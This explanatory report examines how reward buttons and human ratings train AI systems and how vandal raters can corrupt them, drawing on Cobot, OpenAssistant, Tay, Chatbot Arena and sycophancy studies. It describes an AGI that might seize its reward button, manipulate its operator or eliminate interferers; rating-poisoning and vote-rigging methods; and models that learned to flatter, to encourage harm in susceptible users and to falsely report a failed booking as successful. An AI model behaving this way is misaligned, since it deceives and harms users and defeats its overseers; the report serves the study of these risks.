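# Reward buttons for AI systems and their vulnerability to malicious raters

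## What is a reward button, and how does a press change an AI system?

A reward button is any control through which a person sends an AI system approval or punishment that is then used to train it. It can be a physical button or the thumbs-up icon under a chatbot's reply. Each use of it is a press, whether it approves or punishes, and a rater is a person who presses or who picks the better of two outputs. Developers rely on raters because many of the qualities they want from a system, such as tact or a clear explanation, have no formula, but people can often recognise them. This reliance is a weakness because some raters deliberately give false ratings, for fun, for a cause or for profit. This report calls such a rater a vandal, though many research papers use the word "troll".

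### One trusted operator

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers the simplest case, in which one honest person operates one button. The button controls a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The machine learns by reinforcement. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward, and its later behaviour shifts toward whatever came before high rewards. Programmers write the code that produces the reward, so they could connect that code to a button on a wall. Byrnes argues that after a few presses the machine would want the operator to press again, much as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it. The operator can then offer a press in exchange for work, such as a finished app or a better solar cell. In one of his examples, the press depends on a bank withdrawal.

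Byrnes sets four conditions. The machine must have received some presses, because just hearing about the button would not change its motives. It must be able to see the press, perhaps over a video feed, so that it learns to associate the reward with the press. Competing rewards, such as a built-in curiosity drive, must be weak or switched off. The operator must also have a record of pressing the button when he said he would, or the machine has no reason to believe the offer.

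Byrnes still calls the plan terrible. The machine would care about getting the button pressed and not about the operator's long-term interests. Once it was capable enough, it would have reason to seize the button or manipulate the operator into pressing it, and to wipe out anyone who might interfere. Better security would only delay this. Byrnes considers replacing the button with secret number sequences that the operator hands out one by one, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but finds it only marginally better. He also considers using the button briefly to get the machine to devise a safer method of control. That could fail because the machine might earn its press with a convincing plan that doesn't work, and because subverting the setup is probably easier than solving the problem.

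One commenter doubted the first step, arguing that a clever machine might not go on wanting the press because human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts have many other drives that compete with the drug, and that his plan removes those drives at the start.

This discussion assumes that the operator is honest and that the danger is what the AI might do to the button. If strangers can press the button, they pose a different danger, which applies to a simple chatbot as much as to an AGI. A crowd of strangers also fails to meet the conditions Byrnes set for the operator. It has no record of keeping promises because it has never made any collectively, and no one in it has a duty to check the AI's work before pressing.

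This second danger can arise even if the system doesn't want presses or have any notion of a button. Byrnes describes a variant in which the operator pauses the machine after it sends an email, scores the email, and restarts the machine with the reward already delivered. He rejects that plan too, but it is closer to how chatbots learn today, because a training procedure changes the numbers inside the model without the model observing a button press.

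### A press that takes effect at once

Take a system with only two possible replies to some question, A and B. It picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)),

where t is the one number that training can change. At t = 0 the two replies are equally likely, so p = 0.50. A large positive t makes A almost certain and a large negative t makes B almost certain.

Suppose the system replies with A and a rater approves. The learning rule then adds 0.5 × (1 − p) to t. Since p is 0.50, t rises from 0 to 0.25, and p rises to 0.56. If the rater had punished A, the rule would have subtracted the same amount, and p would have fallen to 0.44.

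The factor 0.5 is the step size, which the developer chooses. The factor 1 − p is the slope of the logarithm of p as t changes, so it determines which way t moves to make A more likely, and how strongly. By the same calculation, an approving press after B subtracts 0.5 × p from t. Engineers call rules like this policy-gradient methods. Each press changes t less as the approved reply becomes more common. Five approving presses in a row after A bring p to 0.73, and the fifth adds less than the first.

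A press enters the rule only as a plus or minus sign, so the rater's reasons don't affect the update. A press made as a joke changes t by the same amount as a considered judgement. If a sincere rater approves A and a vandal punishes it the next time it appears, t drops back to 0.03 and p to 0.51, so the false press undoes nearly all of the honest one's effect.

What happens with a crowd? Say that A really is the better reply. Sincere raters approve A and punish B, vandals do the opposite, and a share q of all presses comes from vandals. The average change in t per press is then

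(1 − 2q) × p × (1 − p).

When vandals make 20% of the presses on this particular question (q = 20%), the system still drifts toward A, but at 60% of the speed it would have with honest raters alone. At 50% the drift stops, and above 50% it reverses. Vandals therefore need a majority of the presses to reverse the drift, but a handful of people can be the majority on a question that hardly anyone else asks.

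A press has the most effect when the system is undecided, because the product p × (1 − p) in the formula is largest at p = 0.50. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property of real language models for poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour through false examples or ratings in its training data. The attacker's prompts ask the model to flip a coin between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker then approves the false one.

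If a system learns from each press immediately, its developer has no time to review the press before it changes the system. This also helps a vandal, who can see from the next reply whether the last press worked.

### Presses that wait in a file

Developers of large language models usually store button presses and use them later. Each press creates a record, which Hillel and colleagues write as the prompt, the model's reply, and the feedback f, equal to +1 for approval or −1 for punishment. Once records have accumulated, the developer can discard some, mix the rest with other data, and run a round of preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those people rated well. The new version then goes out to all users, including the great majority who never pressed a button.

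Ratings come in two main forms. In an approve/punish rating, the rater judges a single reply. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. A punish rating doesn't show what a better reply would have been, and a pairwise choice doesn't show whether either reply was good.

Each form has its own tuning methods, and some work directly on the ratings. They start from a frozen copy of the model, made before tuning, and compare the new model with it. For any reply, let r be the logarithm of the probability that the new model gives that reply, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. A positive r means that tuning has made the reply more likely. For approve/punish ratings, Hillel and colleagues used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which tries to make this quantity small for each record:

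1 − σ( f × β × (r − z) ).

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the two-reply example, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and z measures how far the new model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. As before, the rater supplies only a sign, f. Shrinking the quantity means raising r when f is +1 and lowering it when f is −1.

For pairwise choices they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

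−log σ( β × (r of the chosen reply − r of the rejected reply) ).

In the simplest case, this method matches the earlier rule exactly. In the two-reply system, with β = 1 and a frozen copy at t = 0, the difference between the two values of r is t. One training step of size 0.5 on the choice "A over B" then adds 0.5 × (1 − p) to t, as an approving press did, and raises p from 0.50 to 0.56. If the rater falsely chooses B instead, the step lowers p to 0.44.

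A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, while the example has only one. The model uses the same numbers to reply to every prompt, so a good rating on one question can improve its answers to similar questions. A vandal's false rating can also affect replies in other conversations.

Other developers put a second model, called a reward model, between the raters and the system. It learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. With pairwise data, it gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores until σ(score of A − score of B) matches how often raters preferred A. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more common. The advantage is that one batch of ratings can steer far more replies than any rater read. But if false ratings have taught the reward model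 to score a bad habit highly, it will also reward that habit in replies that no malicious rater saw.

In practice, human ratings are one signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model then behind ChatGPT. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Their relative weights affect the result. In April 2025, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The effect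 of a press therefore depends on the weight given to its signal, which the rater never sees.

Storing presses gives a developer time to look for odd accounts, limit how much any one person counts, or discard a batch. But damage shows up only after a new version has reached everyone, when the false presses are mixed with many others.

### Who presses

Volunteer raters are neither paid nor selected. Some come specifically to rate, such as visitors to a public site that compares chatbots, but most are ordinary users who press a thumbs icon while doing something else. Paid raters work under instructions, and whoever hires them can test or dismiss them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company finds such workers through data work platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Companies often train the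 same model on feedback from both groups. OpenAI's undated document *Privacy designed with intelligence* lists the company's sources of human feedback as AI trainers, employees, red teamers (people who probe a system for faults), and users whose settings allow it.

Paid raters usually judge replies to prompts that somebody else has set, but ordinary users write their own. This matters for vandalism because pressing the button can submit the prompt along with the rating. When a user of Claude presses a thumbs button, the company stores the entire related conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that such conversations may be used in training. At OpenAI, people who have opted out of training can still send a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to *How your data is used to improve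 model performance*. A vandal with an ordinary account therefore controls both the prompt and the rating, and can strongly influence the model's reply by choosing the prompt well.

### How much human ratings still count

Some of the feedback that raters used to give now comes from two other sources, neither of which has a button that a stranger could press. With AI-written feedback, a model grades the replies, often against a list of written principles. With automatically checked rewards, a program sets the reward by running the code that the model wrote, comparing its answer to a sum with the known answer, or passing its proof to a proof checker.

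Developers still use human ratings, though. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data, examples of instructions, and data for reinforcement learning among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) adds that the reinforcement learning can draw on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, where programs can check many of the answers.

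Anthropic's position is similar. Its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. The summary doesn't specify whether people or an AI made the choices, but the system card of September 2026 describes people doing preference selection. According to the same card, post-training aims for behaviour that fits Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. Raters are therefore one means of training the model towards those values.

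It is less clear whether OpenAI still trains its models on user ratings. In April 2025, the company stated in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals helped to train its models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) does not mention ratings. The summary lists possible training material, including users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, examples of office work from experienced professionals, and synthetic data, which is text and other material that models generate. An OpenAI help page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, describes synthetic data as increasingly common in some training processes. The absence of ratings from the summary is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the summary follows a form that covers sources of data and has no box for reward signals.

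None of these documents gives the number of human ratings or their weight against the other signals, so nobody outside the companies can say how much a press counts in 2026. Human ratings probably matter least where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, and most for tone, tact and advice, which no program can check. AI graders only partly reduce this reliance on human ratings, because a grader trained on human ratings can pass on the effects of any false ones.

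## What happened when open communities were allowed to train a machine?

Cobot was a program that took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990. In 2000 its designers gave it a reward button that any user could press. They published the number of presses, which today's chatbot companies keep private.

### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is laid out as a mansion whose rooms work as chat channels. Users talk and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. Cobot connected like any other user in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to others, chatting a little and answering questions about who talked to whom.

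From 10 May 2000, Cobot also acted unprompted. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that it chose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, or comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"). Four other actions raised sport or politics, by proposing the subject or quoting the *Boston Globe*. The last two started a roll call, a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a feeling, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in.

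Users trained Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". The designers also gave less weight to some verbs that people already used on Cobot, so a hug counted as a mild reward and a spank as a mild punishment. The program credited each reward or punishment to the most recent of the nine unprompted actions. This introduced errors because Cobot still chatted in its old way, and a user who rewarded a witty reply was rewarding whatever unprompted action had come before it.

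In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about 5%. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. One person, whom the designers call User M, responded to 594, nearly a fifth of the actions that got a response.

Cobot kept a separate policy for each user, a set of probabilities for its nine actions. If it had learned nothing, each action would have had a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for that user gave them a probability of 0.99. User S, who responded to 69 actions, preferred comments on the room, which had a probability of 0.38 in that user's policy. For most other users, the probabilities stayed nearly equal. These users gave feedback too rarely to show a clear preference, and some may not have had one.

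The learning also changed Cobot's public behavior. It started more roll calls when User M was in the room and returned to a more even mix of actions when User M left.

### Why each user had a separate policy

The designers expected different people to want different things from Cobot, so it mattered a great deal who was in the room. A single shared policy would have had to learn these differences from fewer than 700 responses a month, while tracking whether each of about 250 people was present. Separate policies made the learning faster, which mattered because users who saw no effect from their presses would soon have stopped pressing. The designers also foresaw that a few enthusiasts would do much of the training, and they didn't want those people to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

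To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies of the people present. For the method, its designers refer to Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, who starts by giving each person present one vote. A vote spreads a total of 1 over the possible actions, and the program averages the votes. In the simplest case, with n people present,

probability of action a = (v₁(a) + v₂(a) + … + vₙ(a)) / n,

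where v₁(a) is the part of the first person's vote that goes to action a, and so on.

Suppose User M's vote assigns a probability of 0.99 to one kind of roll call, and everyone else in the room is indifferent and assigns it 0.11. Cobot then starts that roll call with probability 0.29 if four other people are present, and 0.20 if nine are. User M's 594 responses determined what the vote favored but gave it no more weight than anyone else's.

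Adding up everyone's rewards would have given more control to users who gave larger rewards. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that each resident can reward by turning a dial. A resident who always turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control. LambdaMOO had the same problem, because a user could press several times after one action and the program summed the presses. User S's feedback averaged about 1.5 in strength per action, compared with about 1.0 for User M.

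Shelton's full method does more than average people's votes. If one person wants only action A and another wants an even mix of A and B, the second can get that mix under a plain average by voting entirely for B. But if the first person then leaves the room, that vote produces B every time, which nobody wanted. The program therefore stores what each person wants and recalculates the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Shelton argues that no one can gain by lying about their rewards, since the program already casts the most effective vote on each person's behalf.

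That argument applies only to people who exaggerate. A vandal who really wants Cobot to be annoying does not need to lie, and gets the same share of control as everyone else. Each account gets a share, so a person who connected under several names would get several. Shelton tested the method only in small simulations without human raters, and Isbell and colleagues report no comparison with a single shared policy, so it is hard to say how much the separate policies achieved.

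They also did not measure deliberate false presses. The misuse they describe in their longer account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), mostly concerned Cobot's other features. Cobot published a ranking of its favourite "playmates", based on who interacted with it most, and users competed for higher places. One boasted of working hard to overtake Isbell's character. Others filled the room with noise by repeatedly questioning Cobot aloud. The designers eventually let a group of trusted regulars order Cobot to ignore a particular player.

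### When satisfied users stop pressing

Cobot's average reward fell even as its policies for users like M and S came to match what those users wanted. In most reinforcement learning, a rising average reward is the standard sign of success.

Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by September. People also stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback in later months, when Cobot was doing what they liked. Rewards and punishments both became rarer, so growing anger is a poor explanation. Boredom with the button is harder to rule out, because the records look the same whether a user was bored or contented.

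Chatbot developers have the same difficulty. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, write that users often rate fewer than a few percent of exchanges, and that dissatisfied users are more likely to do so. They cite one deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its replies were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. If both figures are right, a dissatisfied user would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to rate a reply as a satisfied one. The 83% comes from an earlier publication describing the same correction method, so it is not an independent check.

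Ratings alone can't show which figure is right. A record of 34 approving presses and 66 punishing ones could come from a system that pleases 34% of its users, if all users are equally likely to press, or from one that pleases 83%, if unhappy users press far more often. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated skewed feedback on a public dataset, treating scores from the language model GPT-4 as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough advance estimates of how often approving presses arrive and how far punishing ones outnumber them. Without those estimates, the corrections were off by 22 to 33 points.

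Complaints may not always dominate the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which includes an analysis of conversations that Claude's users had rated, warns that people may press most after especially helpful exchanges as well as especially bad ones. People who don't press a button aren't necessarily indifferent. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, through about 36,000 turns of conversation. They pressed the thumbs buttons far less often than they showed pleasure or annoyance in the wording of their prompts.

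A vandal gains influence when satisfied users stop pressing the button. Suppose that a system learns one shared policy, and that on a given question honest users make 90 presses in the first month while a vandal makes 10. The vandal's share of the presses, q, is 10%, so by the formula for a mixed crowd, 1 − 2q, the system learns at 80% of its full speed. A few months later, the honest users are happy and make only 10 presses. If the vandal still makes 10, the two sides cancel out and the learning stops.

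### Volunteers who wrote and ranked

Open Mind Common Sense, which also began in 2000, asked the public for knowledge instead of ratings. Untrained volunteers typed everyday facts into a website for AI programs to use. The project collected more than 700,000 pieces of information, and about 14,000 people registered with its English-language site. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, the reasoning was that AI involves a lot of tedious work, which thousands of internet volunteers could share if the tasks were small, and fun enough to attract people.

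A typed fact is easier to check than a button press because anyone can read the statement later and judge whether it is true, while a press records only approval or disapproval. Relying on fun also skews participation towards people who enjoy that kind of task.

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, wrote replies as the assistant, and rated one another's messages, according to Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), *OpenAssistant Conversations*. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. They also ranked competing replies to the same prompt, and the project trained reward models on those rankings.

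The organisers expected vandals, so they let volunteers label messages as spam, a category that included obvious trolling. If several volunteers labelled a message as spam, the site removed it automatically. Messages labelled for problems such as hate speech or personal information went to a human moderator. The site also awarded points, which counted towards public leaderboards. A volunteer who wrote a reply earned many of those points only later, if other volunteers ranked it highly, and could lose points if they agreed that it was spam.

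Moderators had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received. It helped a few moderators watch thousands of volunteers. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written, and the site excluded deleted material from the training data.

To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones. The deleted messages averaged 1.97% for obscenity and 1.39% for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.57% and 0.18% for the retained ones. The moderators had clearly removed some of the worst material. But the scores were low even for deleted messages, so a toxicity filter alone would have missed much of what the moderators rejected. Some of those messages may have been false or badly written,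 and deleting a message also meant deleting its replies.

This test covers only what people wrote, since a dishonest ranking contains no text for Detoxify to score. The Trollboard counted complaints about a user's contributions, but other volunteers had no obvious way to complain about a ranking. A vandal could have written polite messages, ranked the worst replies first, and stayed off the board. The project did combine several people's rankings through a voting method, which would have diluted a single bad one.

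The volunteers were also an unusual group. English dominated because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source programmers, and Spanish came second after well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of the raters were male and their median age was 26, but these figures cover only the 270 people who chose to answer a survey the organisers advertised on the project's chat server.

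### A few people give most of the ratings

A few power users contributed a large part of the OpenAssistant data, much as User M had dominated Cobot's training. Larger volunteer systems have the same imbalance today. On the social network X, Community Notes volunteers rate short notes that add context to posts, and their ratings help decide which notes everyone sees. About 20% of these raters give roughly 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the most active 1% account for 23.1% of ratings and the most active 10% for 61.5%.

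Researchers often summarise such imbalances with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does almost everything. *Two Fault Lines* reports a coefficient of 0.718 for Community Notes. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) found a much higher one, 0.941, among 6,654 speakers in the Pashto section of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech.

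Volunteer projects often depend on heavy contributors, and nothing suggests that User M was insincere. But heavy contributors give so much of the feedback that it reflects fewer people's views than the size of the crowd suggests. On Community Notes, active raters also return to the same authors more often than chance would explain. The same habit would help a vandal, who needs a majority of the presses only on the chosen target. Cobot's separate policies were an early form of per-user limit, which reduces this advantage as long as each person has only one account.

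### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young Americans. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay began repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own, as eWeek reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft suspended the experiment and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability.

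Microsoft's chatbot Tay took in users' words, not button presses, and it is unclear how much vandals trained it. Some of the offensive tweets came from people who asked Tay to repeat what they had written, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Repeating a sentence requires no learning and need not change how a chatbot answers the next person. Tay composed other offensive tweets itself. It may have learned those from users' messages, but a fault in its original data or in how it chose replies could also have produced them, and Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw.

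Tay is therefore good evidence that an organised group can find a weakness in a public chatbot within a day, even when a large company has prepared for abuse. It doesn't help estimate how many false presses would corrupt a system that learns from ratings. Meta's later chatbot, BlenderBot 3, is more relevant to that question because it did collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses from the public.

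## How do vandals differ from careless, dissenting and easily pleased raters?

Most of the poor messages that members of the public sent to the chatbot BlenderBot 3 were not abusive. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid workers judged 31% of people's messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The other poor messages were off topic, nonsensical, wrong or otherwise faulty. A developer who treated every poor message as an attack would have been wrong more often than not, and even a rude user may rate honestly.

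### Intent, and what a press records

Wikipedia's editors also have to distinguish vandals from people who mean well. The site's policy, quoted in the essay *Avoid the word "vandal"*, reserves the word "vandalism" for deliberate attempts to obstruct the project. It excludes any good-faith edit, even one that is misguided or defies consensus. Another Wikipedia essay, *Vandals versus Trolls*, separates vandals from newcomers who are trying things out, and advises editors to talk to a person before blocking them. But The Signpost (2008), Wikipedia's newspaper, warned that "many users accidentally treat content disputes as vandalism".

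A rating is false if it misstates what the rater thinks of the output, and a vandal gives false ratings on purpose. A careless rater who presses the button without reading the output isn't reporting any opinion, while someone who sincerely dislikes a good answer is giving a true rating.

A button press doesn't include a reason, so a joke, an accidental press and a sincere objection look identical. An editor can read a suspicious edit and ask its writer what it was for, but a developer can only guess at a rater's intent from many presses by the same account. The guess is often poor because different kinds of rater leave similar patterns.

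| Rater | Pattern to expect | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal who wants amusement | Approves absurd or offensive replies, often to prompts written to provoke them, and loses interest after a while | Confused rater |
| Campaigner | Presses one way on one subject and ignores the rest, often at the same time as others | Honest dissenter |
| Commercial attacker | Favours one company's model, with ordinary ratings elsewhere as cover | Honest dissenter who likes that model |
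| Careless rater | Presses at random, or gives the same rating every time | Any honest rater, on questions that divide people |
| Confused rater | Repeats one mistake, such as punishing an accurate summary because the news is bad | Vandal who reverses ratings |
| Honest dissenter | Agrees with most people on most things and differs consistently on a few subjects | Campaigner |

These categories can overlap. A campaigner who punishes replies he genuinely dislikes is also a dissenter. He becomes a vandal when he punishes a reply for helping the other side, even though he thinks it is fair.

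Researchers don't always use intent to distinguish vandals from careless raters. Ju and colleagues simulated users who write messages and label them safe or unsafe. Their ordinary "troll" reverses 80% of the labels, on the assumption that most trolls are part-time. Other trolls label everything safe, or write only unsafe messages and label them safe. The researchers also include a "lazy troll", who mislabels messages through laziness or error and is therefore a careless rater.

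Real bad raters can be harder to spot than simulated ones. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified bad raters. These were 19 of 123 people who judged harmful language and 40 of 207 who answered a survey of online workers. Most of them gave answers that varied about as much as everyone else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas many filters look for random answers.

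Carelessness does less damage than vandalism, press for press. In the earlier two-reply system, random presses push towards A as often as towards B. Approving everything also has no average effect, because the more common reply gets more presses but each one moves the system less. If careless raters of either sort make a share c of the presses and vandals make a share q, the average change per press is

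(1 − c − 2q) × p × (1 − p).

With 20% careless presses and no vandals, the system learns at 80% of full speed, compared with 60% for the same share of vandal presses. Careless raters can slow learning, but on average they can't reverse it.

### How far bad votes can move a ranking

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) measures the effect of bad votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. The site scores every model from these choices, in the same way a reward model learns to score replies.

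Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad vote. Apathetic votes come from visitors who don't care and click at random. Adversarial votes come from someone who wants to promote a particular model. Arbitrary votes come from people who try their best on a question with no clear answer.

For the first two kinds, they took 55,000 published votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced a share of the votes with random ones, or with votes for a chosen model, and ranked the models again. They did this for three models.

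| Model | Original rank | Random votes: 1%, 5%, 10% | Votes for the model: 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21, 20, 21 | 23, 21, 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39, 41, 34 | 36, 32, 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38, 38, 41 | 34, 34, 29 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. The same share of adversarial votes raised all three, by between four and eleven places according to these ranks, although the paper gives the largest gain as nine. Some of the movement must be chance, because Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places when 1% of the votes were cast to favour it. The three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the votes, and a model with few votes is easier to move. The experiment shows that a tenth of the votes can reorder the middle of the table, but not what they would do to the leaders. Nobody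 knows what share of real visitors are apathetic.

An attacker must first recognise the favoured model's replies, since the site hides the models' names. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker developed the model and can run it privately. Their program counts how many words in a reply are among those the model would probably have chosen at that point. It identified 91% to 100% of the model's replies and rejected 87% to 90% of the others. In October 2024 they also got 100 automated queries past the live site's bot checks, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

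In a study of arbitrary votes, four computer science students judged answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, on points including reasoning and writing style. The students cared about the work and had unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect.

If careful people agree this little, disagreement with others is poor evidence of a careless or dishonest vote. An attacker can exploit this by voting on open-ended prompts, where disagreement is expected. Discarding all such votes would also waste information, because disagreement about which of two models is better may mean they are about equally good at that task. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models instead, since people tend to agree more on those than on single replies.

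### Sincere presses that mislead

After OpenAI's April 2025 update, ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. There was no sign of vandals. OpenAI thought the new signal from users' thumbs ratings had probably contributed, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. But the company also named changes involving memory and fresher data as possible causes, and called this an early assessment, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

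As a final check, OpenAI then tried the updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery at that stage and went ahead because of the users' response. The training signal and the trial had the same weakness, since both depended partly on whether people liked a reply at the time. OpenAI later promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

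An experiment at Meta shows more clearly what the presses themselves can do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They added this model's score to existing scores for helpfulness and safety. Then they gave randomly chosen users one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight given to this score. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

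The version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user had typed something unclear. People often leave a heart as a friendly way to end a chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on hearts therefore led the model to say goodbye too often. Users also seldom gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals.

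In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour, using language models to play the users. They took a small open model with safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly tuned it with KTO on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, the chatbot acts as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", approve replies that encourage them to give in, while the others approve sound advice.

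Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It identified them from cues in their background, even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. Although these users were rare overall, they were the majority in their own kind of conversation, and the model learned to treat that kind differently. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

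Williams and colleagues give four reasons feedback can reward harm. People like agreement, they judge before the consequences arrive, they can't see everything the chatbot does, and some of them are malicious. Only the malicious raters are vandals. In an experiment that illustrates the third reason, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the simulated users couldn't see the failure. They tended to punish any mention of an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Because the researchers wrote the instructions for these users, the experiment shows what training would do if such people exist, but not how common they are.

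Real users' ratings of Claude support part of this. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated interactions and flagged those in which the AI might distort a person's beliefs or take over personal judgements and decisions. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where people had acted on the AI's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. It was above average where people had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. An Anthropic reward model, tested on 360 artificial prompts, did little to encourage or discourage replies like those in the flagged interactions.

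Raters' general taste for agreement is weaker than these cases suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's volunteers and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by recruited raters in five countries. Much of this difference came from cases in which the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral claim, however, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The two projects used different questions, instructions and raters, any of which could explain the gap.

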